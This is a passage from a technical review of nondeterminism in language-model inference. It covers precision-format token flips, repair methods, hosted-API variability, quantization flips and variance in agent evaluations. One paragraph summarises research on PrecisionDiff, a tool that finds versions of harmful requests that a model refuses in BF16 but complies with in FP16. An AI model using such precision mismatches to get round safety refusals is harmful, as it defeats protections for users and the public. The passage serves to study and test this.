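For five of the six models, between 49% and 82% of answers diverged. All 100 of the DeepSeek model's answers diverged, 86 of them within the first ten tokens, but probably for a different reason. That model produced invalid numbers inside its layers in FP16, which cannot store anything above 65,504. This looks like overflow rather than a rounding error at a near-tie.

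For TinyLlama, 59 of the 100 answers diverged. Du and colleagues compared the top-two margin at the first differing token with the margin at matched steps in the 41 answers that agreed. They report median margins of about 0.00001 for the diverging answers and 5.9 for those that agreed. However, 30 of the 59 margins were exactly zero, so the median for the diverging answers must be zero, as two of the paper's tables show. The reported 0.00001 may be a stand-in for zero on a logarithmic chart.

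The paper does not explicitly state which format these margins come from. It calls the zeros "perfect BF16 ties", its algorithm reads each run's logits in that run's format, and one analysis takes the smaller of the two runs' margins. The zeros are therefore best understood as pairs of logits that came out equal in BF16, though few would be equal in exact arithmetic.

Some of the contrast with the controls is unavoidable, because the top token can change only at a step with a small margin, while steps from answers that agreed can have any margin. The comparison confirms the flip condition, but it cannot show by itself that the size of the error is unimportant.

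### Error inside the layers

In TinyLlama, the BF16 and FP16 hidden states were 0.002 apart after the first layer and 0.93 apart after the last. The logit vectors were 4.6 apart, which is a difference of about 0.026 in a typical one of the 32,000 logits. The output layer, which computes the logits, therefore increased the absolute distance fivefold, which Du and colleagues describe as amplification. Relative to the size of the vectors, however, the difference halved, from 1.05% to 0.50%.

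The errors were about the same size whether or not the answer diverged. At the last layer, the hidden states differed by 1.02 on average in the diverging group and by 1.14 in the other. The part of the error pointing from the top token towards the runner-up, which can change the margin between them, averaged 0.025 in the diverging group and 0.026 in the other. The tokens flipped where that margin was small. Larger errors would still cause more flips overall, as the comparison with FP32 shows.

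Layer grafting tests where in the model the difference that changes the token arises. At the step where two answers first diverged, Du and colleagues ran the model in BF16 but replaced the hidden state after one layer with the one from the FP16 run, then continued through the remaining layers in BF16. If the difference built up by that layer caused the change, the model should now choose the FP16 token.

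Across 34 prompts, replacing the state after any of the tested layers before the last one produced the FP16 token in about 36% of cases on average. Replacing it after the last layer did so in 65% of cases, and after the final normalization in 71%. Earlier replacements probably work less often because the remaining BF16 layers add new rounding errors.

The paper concludes that the flip arises at the end of the model. But a replacement after the final normalization, which leaves only the output layer in BF16, still changed the token in 71% of cases. Small differences in the hidden state therefore caused most of these flips, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's rough estimate that rounding in the output layer itself accounts for 97.6% of the disturbance to the logits.

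A related test applies the output layer to the hidden states of earlier layers to see which token ranks first. One layer before the end, BF16 and FP16 still ranked the same token first in 97% of the diverging prompts. But the token BF16 eventually chose already ranked first in only 39% of them, compared with 90% of the prompts whose answers agreed. In most diverging prompts, then, BF16's top token changed in the last layer.

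The grafting test left out 25 of the 59 diverging prompts because their flips disappeared when the program recomputed the whole text in one pass. Those flips depended on small differences that had accumulated in the KV cache over many steps. Du and colleagues therefore swapped the caches of the two runs for all 59 prompts. The BF16 model chose the FP16 token in 28 cases when given the FP16 cache, and the FP16 model chose the BF16 token in 21 cases when given the BF16 cache.

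Khan and R found that differences in the cache can make a repair fail. Their program checked several guessed tokens in one pass and recomputed a token by itself whenever its margin was 0.375 or less. The recomputation used the existing cache, and 58 of 100 answers still differed from ordinary one-token-at-a-time decoding, compared with 61 without repair. Even when the program recomputed exactly the tokens that were wrong, 49 answers still differed. Rebuilding the generated part of the cache before each repair removed every difference but took 7.2 passes through the model per token instead of one. LLM-42 avoids this problem by also replacing the drafted keys and values.

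### What the interventions show

Du and colleagues changed the calculation in several ways, each to test an explanation of the flips. The figures are for TinyLlama on GSM8K, and "near-tie" means a margin below 0.001.

| Change | Identical answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | None |
| Round logits to multiples of 0.001 at near-ties | 41% | Under 1% more time |
| Recompute the top eight logits in FP32 at near-ties | 63% | Under 2% more time |
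| Recompute all logits in FP32 at near-ties | 63% | Under 4% more time |
| Recompute all logits in FP32 at every step | 60% | About 2.5 times the time |
| Extend the FP32 recomputation to the final normalization | 44% | Not reported |
| Calculate the whole model in FP32 | 88% | Twice the memory, 38% more time |

Rounding the logits to multiples of 0.001 did not change how much the two formats agreed. If the formats held practically the same scores and differed only in how they compared them, coarser scores should have made them agree, so the paper takes the result as evidence that the scores themselves differ. But the test was too weak to show much, because distinct logits above 2 are already at least 0.001 apart in both formats. Rounding therefore leaves exact ties tied and hardly changes anything else.

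Recomputing only the top two logits worked as well as recomputing all 32,000, so changes in the chosen token rarely involved a third token.

Also recomputing the final normalization reduced agreement from 63% to 44%, and adding the last layer also reduced it. Du and colleagues explain that a partly recomputed run can follow a third path that matches neither of the original two. This would also explain why recomputing the logits at every step did slightly worse than recomputing them only at near-ties.

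Extra precision is not harmful in itself. The 44% match rate is still slightly better than with no repair, and calculating entirely in FP32 raised it to 88%. The remaining 12% of answers differed because each run had already rounded the model's original weights to its own format, and calculating in FP32 cannot restore the lost digits. When both runs used the original FP32 weights, all answers matched.

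Higher precision can also increase error when the aim is to reproduce BF16 output. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) examines how to make one manufacturer's chips match another's. Computing in FP32 brought a Llama model closer to the BF16 reference but moved Qwen1.5-MoE further away on every measure of logit error. This mixture-of-experts model chooses its experts by comparing scores, so near-ties can also occur inside its layers. In the first layer, agreement with the reference on the choice of experts fell from 99.5% to 92.9%.

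At a threshold of 0.001, the repair amounts to a better way of breaking exact ties. It ran at 0.7% to 1.4% of steps, which is about how often BF16 ties occur. It also ran in 30 of the 59 diverging TinyLlama answers, the same number that had a margin of zero, and made 22 of them match. Thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.01 gave the same results because almost no margins lie between those values.

The other 29 answers seem to have had small margins when they diverged, although the paper describes those margins as decisive. The mean margin over all 59 answers was 0.015, so the 29 non-zero margins averaged about 0.03, roughly the size of the typical disturbance. A wider threshold might have caught them. In Khan and R's experiments, repairing only exact ties, with a rebuilt cache, reduced the number of differing answers from 27 to 15 out of 45. Raising the threshold to 0.125, one BF16 step, left no differing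 answers out of 100.

The repair's gains varied by GPU. The gains of 22 points for TinyLlama and 36 for Llama-3.2-3B are for the A10G. TinyLlama gained only 12 points on an A100, while Qwen2.5-3B gained more on the A100 (14 points) and an L4 (20) than on the A10G (3). In a larger A10G test with 300 problems, TinyLlama gained 16 points.

In a separate TinyLlama test, the gain fell from 17 points for single prompts to 7 for batches of two and four, and to zero for batches of eight. Du and colleagues suggest that batching changes the order of addition, which creates another path.

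The repair also fails when every linear layer runs in FP8, an 8-bit format used here with three fraction bits. In that setting, only 10% of TinyLlama's answers matched the BF16 ones, and the repair raised that by one percentage point. When only the output layer was in FP8, the repair with a threshold of 0.25 raised agreement from 30% to 100%. The two runs in that test had identical hidden states, so recomputing the logits could remove the entire difference.

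Developers can train a model to produce fewer near-ties instead of repairing them. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* describes training that penalises small margins between the top two tokens. It reduced token flips between batch sizes by 35% and the share of diverging answers from 53.8% to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The near-ties that remained were no less fragile, and the remaining flips still had a median margin of 0.125.

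### Different tokens, same result

HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems with tests, which make it easy to check whether differently worded programs work equally well. Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical programs in BF16 and FP16 for only 26.2% of the problems, but both programs passed or both failed on 97.6%. On the other four problems, the FP16 program passed and the BF16 program failed, which is too small a difference to show that FP16 is better.

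TinyLlama had the same outcome on 100% of problems and identical tokens on 32%, but this is weak evidence of stability because it solves only one HumanEval problem (0.6%). Two unrelated programs that each solved 0.6% of the problems at random would agree on 98.8% of outcomes because both would nearly always fail. Qwen2.5-3B solves about half the problems, so chance alone would produce about 50% agreement. Its 97.6% agreement is therefore much better evidence that most differences in wording were harmless.

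The result does not hold for every task. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B solved 27 of 100 problems in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but 9 problems were correct only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16. The number format therefore determined whether the model got 19 of the problems right. An average score can hide such changes because they cancel out. Llama-3.2-3B, run with its intended chat format, solved 66% of the problems, and only 2% switched between correct and incorrect. A more capable model may have fewer borderline problems, but two models are too few to establish that.

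Comparing answers is more informative than comparing whether each is correct, since two wrong answers can differ. Khan and R compared answers to multiple-choice science questions. Among 192 pairs of differing texts in which both named an option, only 2 pairs named different options.

### Searching for inputs on which formats disagree

Benchmarks measure how often ordinary prompts cause a disagreement, but researchers can also search for prompts that cause one. In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present PrecisionDiff, a tool that searches for inputs on which the same model behaves differently in two number formats. They applied it to safety training, looking for versions of harmful requests that a model refuses in one format and complies with in the other.

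The experiment started from 50 requests and tested four open models with greedy decoding. For 68% to 96% of the requests, depending on the model, the tool found a version that the model refused in BF16 but not in FP16, with an average of 84%. Two copies of a model in the same format always gave identical output. An automatic check classified answers as refusals or not by their first sentence, so some of the "compliant" answers may not have been useful to an attacker.

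The 84% measures how well the search works and is a poor guide to how often users would meet such a disagreement. Random search succeeded for 2% of the requests on Vicuna-7B and for none on Llama-2-7B. The disagreements are therefore rare among arbitrary inputs, but a safety test in one format doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in another.

Wang and colleagues also found that the difference between formats grows most at the input, in the attention blocks of the first layers, and in the final normalization and output layer. Du and colleagues found nothing special about the early layers, but the two papers measure different things. PrecisionDiff divides each increase by the largest difference in any earlier part of the model. Near the input, earlier differences are tiny, so even a small increase counts as a large jump. Grafting measures whether a difference changes the chosen token, and by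 that test the early layers of TinyLlama mattered much less than the last one.

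## How far whole answers differ between set-ups

Two answers differ if even one token changes, so a long answer has more chances to differ. The difference may affect only one word, or it may change the final result, the length of the answer or the actions of a program that relies on it. Researchers have measured each of these effects, and an answer can look stable by one measure but unstable by another.

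### Why long answers diverge more

With a constant flip rate p per token, an answer of n tokens stays the same with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If each token has a probability p = 0.001 of differing between set-ups, 37% of 1,000-token answers stay identical, but only about 0.005% of 10,000-token answers do. The first difference comes after about 1/p tokens on average, here 1,000. Reasoning models sometimes write more than 10,000 tokens of intermediate steps, so their answers can differ almost every time, even if each token is very unlikely to change.

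In practice, p varies between positions because near-ties cluster. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that at many positions one token has a probability close to 1, for example when it completes a word the model has already begun. The risk is concentrated at the few positions where several continuations are plausible. This clustering affects where differences start, but it hardly changes the chance that the whole answer stays the same, which depends on the sum of the individual risks.

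Differences between prompts matter much more. If half of all prompts have p = 0.002 and the other half have p = 0, the average is still 0.001, but 50% of 10,000-token answers stay identical instead of 0.005%. An average flip rate can therefore greatly overstate how many long answers diverge.

### Twelve ways to run the same model

Yuan and colleagues ran four models under every combination of two GPU types (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). Two of the models were reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger model R1, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. The other two were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with a limit of 2,048. The benchmarks were AIME'24 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

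They used four measures for greedy decoding:

- The spread of accuracy is the standard deviation of the benchmark score across the twelve set-ups.
- The spread of length is the standard deviation of the twelve answers' lengths for one problem, averaged over all problems.
- The divergence index is the first position at which any of the twelve answers differs from the others.
- The spread of top-token probability is the standard deviation of the chosen token's probability across set-ups, averaged over all positions before the answers diverge.

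The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500.

| | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with diverging answers | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
| Average divergence index | 65 | 395 | 1,826 |
| Spread of accuracy (points) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Spread of length (tokens) | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |

The paper's main text gives the FP32 share as 2.2% instead of 5.8%, but with either figure, FP32 removes most of the divergence. FP16 mainly delays it. The first difference appears six times as late as in BF16, but accuracy varies just as much because an answer that diverges at token 395 usually has thousands of tokens left.

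For the two reasoning models, the average divergence index was 5 to 10 times as high in FP16 as in BF16 on every benchmark, which fits FP16's eight times finer rounding. In FP32, the chance of diverging at each token, p, did not fall in proportion to the rounding. On the hard programming problems, the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B first differed at token 44 on average in BF16, so p was about 0.023. In FP32, 24% of the problems still had diverging answers. Even if all of those answers ran to the 32,768-token limit, p must have been at least 0.0000085. This is at most 2,700 times smaller than in BF16, although FP32's rounding is 65,536 times finer.

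The likely reason is that rounding FP32 totals to BF16 removes most differences in their last digits, while an FP32 program passes all of them on to the next operation.

The figures for Llama-3.1-8B show how much prompts differ in their risk of divergence. On AIME'24 in BF16, its answers diverged on 53% of the problems, at token 22 on average. If the chance of diverging at each token, p, were constant, these two figures would fit answers about 50 tokens long. The real answers must have been much longer, since their lengths had a spread of 119 tokens. Most answers that did not diverge early therefore never diverged.

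In the paper, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24 in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across set-ups. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and the standard deviation is less than three problems. On the six A100 set-ups, the model solved between 11 and 16 problems. With two GPUs, it solved three fewer when the batch size went from 16 to 32. In FP32 it solved 13 every time. The spread on MATH500, which has many more problems, was about one point.

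**Length.** On AIME'24 in BF16, answer lengths had a spread of more than 9,000 tokens for the two reasoning models, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B. The spread would be about 9,000 if six of the twelve answers to a problem stopped at 6,000 tokens and the other six at 24,000. Yuan and colleagues point out that this undermines research on shortening a model's reasoning, because a change of hardware alone can make the chain of thought shorter or longer.

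### Random sampling is less clear-cut

Many researchers sample several answers to each problem at a temperature above 0, instead of using greedy decoding, and report the average accuracy. Yuan and colleagues tested whether this average also depends on the set-up, using the six combinations of batch size and GPU count on A100s.

On MATH500, with four answers per problem, the average score varied more in BF16 than in FP32 for all four models. The standard deviations were small, at 0.3 to 0.6 points in BF16 and 0.03 to 0.33 in FP32. This pattern did not always hold on AIME'24. With 64 answers per problem, the standard deviation for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was 0.74 points in FP32 and 0.37 in BF16.

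Yuan and colleagues attribute this exception to the small benchmark, on which one answer can shift the score of a single run by 3.33 points. In an average over 64 runs, however, one answer shifts the score by only 0.05 points. A simpler explanation is that a standard deviation calculated from six values is uncertain by about a third, so 0.74 and 0.37 are hard to tell apart.

The runs seem to have used fixed random seeds, since Qwen2.5-7B scored exactly the same on AIME'24 in all six FP32 set-ups. Even with fixed seeds, once rounding changes one sampled token, the rest of the answer is practically a new random draw. The spread between set-ups then mostly reflects the model's ordinary sampling variation, whatever the number format, which is a reason to expect irregular results. Taking more samples reduces this spread.

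Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling with many runs and error bars where there is enough computing power, and FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run.

### LayerCast

FP32 takes twice the memory of BF16 and, according to Yuan and colleagues, about twice the time. They built LayerCast to reduce memory use. It stores the weights in BF16, converts each matrix to FP32 just before using it, and does all the arithmetic in FP32. Only one converted matrix has to be in memory at a time.

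LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32, and answers diverged on fewer than 3.4% of MATH500 problems. With LayerCast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got the same AIME'24 score on all six A100 set-ups, as it did in FP32. On MATH500, the accuracy spread was 0.11 points, compared with 0.13 in FP32 and 1.14 in BF16.

Yuan and colleagues give no running time for LayerCast, but it is unlikely to be faster than FP32 because it does the same arithmetic and adds a conversion step. It makes flips rare but can't rule them out, because it doesn't change the order of addition. Batch-invariant kernels, by contrast, remove the effect of the batch entirely.

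### Models that can be reached only through an API

Customers of a hosted model can measure its stability only by sending the same request repeatedly and comparing the answers. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) proposed two measures. The total agreement rate for raw text, TARr@N, is the share of questions on which all N runs return identical text. TARa@N is the share of questions on which a program extracts the same final answer from all N runs, so "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as equal.

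The published version of the paper, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025), reports tests from February 2025 on models that are now old. Each of five models answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. These are some of the results when the prompt included worked examples:

| Model and task | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs |
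|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, following directions | 46.0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o, humorous names | 0% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college mathematics | 0% | 7.0% |

GPT-4o never repeated its text exactly on two of these tasks. Its answers almost always stayed the same on one task but changed on half the questions in the other, so raw agreement is a poor guide to whether the answers agree. Both text and answer agreement were lower for longer outputs, as the survival formula predicts.

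Agreement rates also depend on the number of runs. If each run independently gives the usual answer 95% of the time, ten runs will all give it on only about 60% of questions.

On some tasks, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by up to 15 points in accuracy. The paper also combines the ten runs into two scores. The "best possible" score counts a question as correct if any run got it right, and the "worst possible" score counts it only if all ten did. The paper reports a gap of about 70 points between these two scores, but no single run had either score. For Mixtral on college mathematics, they were 75% and 3%, and the median accuracy was 31.5%. A model with an independent 31.5% chance of getting each question right in each run would score about 98% and 0%, so Mixtral's answers were more consistent than that.

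Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the cause, but two of their findings fit the batching explanation. Llama-3-8B gave repeatable results when they ran it on their own GPU without speed optimizations. A fine-tuned copy of GPT-3.5 was also more stable than the standard one, perhaps because no other customer's requests shared its batches. However, a customer can't rule out other causes, such as a provider sending requests to different versions of a model.

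Outputs can differ in their text and still give the user the same result. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that 1% to 7% of greedy outputs differed as strings across several data-processing tasks, but a language model used as a judge rated the outputs equivalent in more than 99% of cases. Such a judge is more flexible than a program that extracts answers, but it can also make mistakes.

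Newer models make even these simple tests harder. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) cites Microsoft documentation that lists temperature and token probabilities as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models. A direct request to OpenAI with temperature 0 returns an error, but the same request succeeds through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. Researchers can therefore think they are testing greedy decoding when they are testing random sampling. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, omits the setting for such models and marks their temperature-0 results with an asterisk.

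### Variation in token probabilities

Fu and colleagues recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each position to find disturbances too small to change a token. They tested four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei Ascend 910, running each of ten questions 50 times in batches with other, randomly chosen questions. For each token, they calculated the standard deviation and range of its probability. They stopped at the first position where any run chose a different token, so that the probabilities they compared all followed from the same text.

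About 90% of the probabilities had a range below 0.01 percentage points, and about 1% had a range of 5 points. The large ranges occurred almost only for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. The logits themselves varied about equally at all probabilities, so the difference comes from the softmax function. If one logit moves by a small amount δ and the others stay the same, the token's probability p changes by about

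p · (1 − p) · δ.

With δ = 0.1, the probability changes by 0.025 at p = 0.5, by 0.016 at p = 0.2 or p = 0.8, and by 0.001 at p = 0.99.

The variation was similar for all four models, on all four chips, and in versions of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that models differ in stability mainly because some have more positions with close competitors or write longer answers. They suggest that a single run could be enough to estimate how sensitive an answer is. Felicio's formula for the flip rate is based on the same idea, since its only inputs are the density of small margins and the typical size of a disturbance.

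Fu and colleagues also warn that numerical noise matters when the temperature is above 0. The noise does change individual samples, but if it moves a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.52, the same random number leads to a different choice in only about 2% of cases. That shift is small compared with the randomness that sampling adds on purpose.

### Background temperature

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, express the variation of a hosted model as a temperature. Let I be the conditions under which a server handles a request, such as its batch, hardware and kernels. The equivalent temperature T_n(I) is the sampling temperature at which a noise-free system would vary as much as the real system does at temperature 0. The background temperature is its average over all such conditions:

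T_bg = E[T_n(I)].

No noise-free copy of a commercial model is available, so Messina and Scotta compare the commercial model with a small open model that they run themselves. They sent OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano each of 200 TruthfulQA questions 100 times at temperature 0, with answers of at most 32 tokens, and recorded the share of runs that gave the most common answer to each question. They then ran the open model SmolLM3-3B 32 times per question at many temperatures between 0 and 1. The two models' shares matched best when SmolLM3-3B ran at 0.05, so they used that temperature as their estimate for gpt-4.1-nano.

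With Llama-3.2-3B as the reference, the best match was 0.10. The final estimate is the average of the two. Three other hosted models answered 30 of the questions.

| Model | Reference SmolLM3-3B | Reference Llama-3.2-3B | Background temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| gemini-2.0-flash | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.065 |
| grok-3-mini | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| claude-sonnet-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

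The idea works fairly well because low-temperature sampling, like rounding error, changes tokens mainly at near-ties. Sampling at temperature T amounts to adding random noise of scale T to each logit, which is how SGLang's deterministic mode samples. The noise in the gap between two tokens' logits has a standard deviation of about 1.8 × T. For a background temperature of 0.075, this is 0.14, close to the BF16 spacing of 0.125 for logits between 16 and 32. OpenAI does not say which format gpt-4.1-nano uses, but BF16 rounding could plausibly cause variation of this size.

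These estimates are rough. Changing the reference model doubled the estimate for gpt-4.1-nano, and the limit of 32 tokens matters even more. The answers in the Thinking Machines experiment first differed at token 103, so this method would have given that server a background temperature of 0. The zero for claude-sonnet-4 shows only that the first 32 tokens of its answers to 30 questions were stable.

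### Answer flips after quantization

Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights in fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16. This disturbs the calculation much more than changing the order of addition does, and the disturbance is the same on every run. Developers usually check a quantized model by comparing its average accuracy with the original's.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that quantization changed average accuracy by no more than 2% but changed up to 13.6% of answers. The paper calls these changes flips. The average stayed almost the same because about as many answers became correct as became wrong.

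This balance is surprising at first because, on a question with four options, any change to a correct answer makes it wrong, but a wrong answer that changes at random becomes correct only one time in three. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and quantization makes 20 of those wrong. To keep the score at 700, about 60 of the 300 wrong answers must change so that 20 become right, which means wrong answers change at seven times the rate of correct ones. This would make sense if the model's preferred option has a smaller lead on questions it gets wrong.

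Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, repeated the comparison with five open models and several levels of compression. They count a flip when an answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They also compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens after the prompt, using the total variation distance

TVD = ½ · Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|,

where P and Q are the original and the quantized model's probabilities for token v. A TVD of 0.2 means that 20% of the probability has moved to other tokens. The table compares two 4-bit methods on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. Q4_0 uses the same precision throughout, while Q4_K keeps more bits for sensitive parts of the model.

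| Model and method | Accuracy (BF16) | Accuracy (4-bit) | Flips | TVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Q4_K | 77.3% | 77.1% | 2.7% | 0.052 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Q4_0 | 77.3% | 77.2% | 4.1% | 0.215 |
| Teuken-7B, Q4_K | 68.9% | 69.2% | 3.4% | 0.136 |
| Teuken-7B, Q4_0 | 68.9% | 68.7% | 4.8% | 0.560 |
| Mistral-7B, Q4_K | 78.8% | 77.6% | 3.3% | 0.009 |
| Mistral-7B, Q4_0 | 78.8% | 76.9% | 4.1% | 0.030 |

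For Llama and Teuken, flips show a difference between the two methods that accuracy does not. Qamar and colleagues argue that the TVD shows even more, and within each model it does rise along with the flips. It is a poor guide for comparing models, though. Mistral lost the most accuracy although its TVD was tiny, while Teuken's TVD reached 0.56 with almost no loss of accuracy. The TVD describes only the first token after the prompt, whereas the test picks an answer by comparing the probabilities of complete options.

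A flip rate of zero can be misleading too. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two small models had no flips even at 2-bit compression, because they answered "True" to every question.

Flip rates depend heavily on how much text a model writes before it answers. Switching Qwen2.5-3B from BF16 to FP16 changed the outcome on 19 of 100 GSM8K problems, far more than the 3% to 5% in the table, even though this switch disturbs the model much less than 4-bit compression does. The two tests use different models and questions, but they also differ in format. On GSM8K the model first writes out its working, where any flipped token can change the result, whereas in the PIQA test it writes nothing.

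### What each measure detects and misses

| Measure | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement of text | Any change in wording | Whether the change matters |
| Divergence index | How early the texts separate | How different they become afterwards |
| Agreement of extracted answers | Any change in the result | Changes in the reasoning |
| Spread of accuracy | Changes in the overall score | Flips that cancel out |
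| Answer flips | Flips that cancel out | One wrong answer replacing another |
| Spread of length | Changes in the cost of an answer | Different answers of equal length |
| Spread of token probabilities | Disturbances too small to change a token | Everything after the texts diverge |
| Total variation distance | Shifts anywhere in the next-token probabilities | Whether the answer depends on them |
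| Background temperature | The overall variability of a hosted model | Its cause, and differences later in the text |

Yuan and colleagues prefer to compare set-ups by the spread of token probabilities rather than the spread of accuracy. Accuracy is a noisy indicator of numerical error because chance largely determines whether a disturbance flips a token and whether that flip changes a result. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500 in BF16, the probability spread fell steadily from 0.0038 at a batch size of 8 to 0.0034 at 32. Over the same range, the accuracy spread rose from 0.76 to 1.30 points, then fell to 1.12.

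Even with the more sensitive measure, the results depend on what the experiment varies. Fu and colleagues found that larger batches increase the variation in token probabilities, while Yuan and colleagues found the opposite. Yuan and colleagues changed the type and number of GPUs at a fixed batch size, whereas Fu and colleagues kept the GPU fixed and changed the other questions in the batch. Larger batches could reduce differences between machines and still make the output for one question more sensitive to the others in its batch.

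### Larger models and agents

Most of these measurements come from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters answering a single question. In an agent, a model repeatedly calls tools and uses the results to choose its next step. Each result is added to the model's input, so an early difference can lead to different files, error messages and decisions.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They paired each of three models, the largest with 123 billion parameters, with each of two agent programs, and ran each pairing ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at the developers' recommended temperature.

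At temperature 0, the share of problems the agents solved had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points across runs. It was not lower than with random sampling in any of the six combinations. Qwen3-32B, for example, solved 22.3% on average in one agent program, with single runs between 19.8% and 25.2%. If the agent had solved each of the 500 problems independently with a 22.3% chance, the standard deviation would have been 1.9 points, almost the same as the measured 1.8. Two runs typically diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

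Setting the temperature to 0 also made one model much worse. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for programming, solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same agent program. For the largest model, Devstral-2, the temperature made no significant difference.

Average scores don't show how unreliable an agent is on individual problems. In the other agent program, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on average at temperature 1. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but 15.5% in all five.

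Rounding may not be the only cause of the variation at temperature 0, because tools can also return different results or take different amounts of time. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) avoids this problem by using simulated tools that always return the same result for the same request. But it runs the models at temperature 1, so it cannot separate the effect of rounding from that of random sampling. Using such tools with greedy decoding would isolate the effect of rounding.

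A pass-or-fail score can also hide differences in what an agent did. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) describes medical-ordering agents that each repeated the same task five times. In 38 groups of runs, the orders differed but the verdict was always the same. In 36 of those, the agent failed every time, but in different ways. In the other two, it passed every time, and the orders differed only in the label attached to an identical procedure code.

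## Sensitivity to small changes in the prompt text

A model may change its answer when someone edits the prompt slightly, for example by adding a space, replacing a separator or reordering the answer options. Even an edit this small changes the model's internal values far more than a rounding error does. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, therefore distinguishes repeatability, which is tested by rerunning the same prompt, from robustness, which is tested by changing the prompt's wording or order.

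### How large one changed token is

The smallest prompt edit that changes the model's input replaces, adds or removes one token's embedding vector. *LLaCO* (2026) scaled the embedding vectors of eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B, to length 1 and measured the cosine between a token's vector and its nearest neighbour. The average ranged from 0.23 to 0.49 across the models. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine c are √(2 − 2c) apart, so the nearest other token is typically 1.0 to 1.2 away, which is at least the length of the vector itself.

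For Llama-3.1-8B, this distance can be compared with the rounding-scale steps that Islam and colleagues tested. If the 4,096 entries of an embedding are typically about 0.01 in size, the embedding has a length of about 0.64.

| Change to one embedding | Distance moved |
|---|---|
| Average limit below which every output bit stays the same in FP32 | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Rounding every entry to FP32 | At most 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
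| Rounding every entry to BF16 | At most 0.0025 |
| Replacing the token with its nearest neighbour | About 0.6 to 0.8 |

The replacement is at least 250 times as large as the worst BF16 rounding error and about seven billion times as large as the limit in the first row. It is also larger than 0.1, a step size at which Llama already responded to the direction of a change rather than to rounding noise.

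These averages could hide a few pairs of tokens that lie very close together. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found that even the closest pair among all 30,522 tokens of BERT-tiny, a very small older model, differed by 0.030 in at least one coordinate. By comparison, BF16 rounding changes a coordinate between 0.5 and 1 by at most 0.002.

Most edits also change more than one vector. An extra space can change how the tokenizer splits the next word, and an added token moves everything after it by one position. Swapping two answer options moves whole phrases.

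Different prompts would normally produce different logits even in exact arithmetic. If a small edit to a prompt changes the answer, a perfectly repeatable server would return the changed answer every time. This sensitivity comes from the function the model learned in training, so more precise arithmetic or batch-invariant kernels cannot remove it. Islam and colleagues blur the distinction between this sensitivity and rounding error when they introduce their work on rounding. They cite a finding that minor prompt changes made 13.78% of correct answers wrong, but those changes altered the text by assigning the model a persona.

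### Measuring the effect of an edit

Researchers commonly report one of two figures. The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy over a set of prompt formats that mean the same thing. The flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes in any way after an edit. As with quantization, it includes changes that cancel out in the average accuracy.

The spread grows with the number of formats, because each new one may be the best or worst so far. Part of the spread is also due to chance. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in each of ten formats, with an independent 50% chance of getting each answer right. The best and worst scores would differ by about five percentage points on average, even though the formats are equally good. In real tests, the chance spread is usually smaller because every format uses the same questions.

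A flip rate needs a control, because some answers would have changed without the edit. The simplest control is to run the unedited prompt twice. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in three runs:

1. The first run uses the original prompts.
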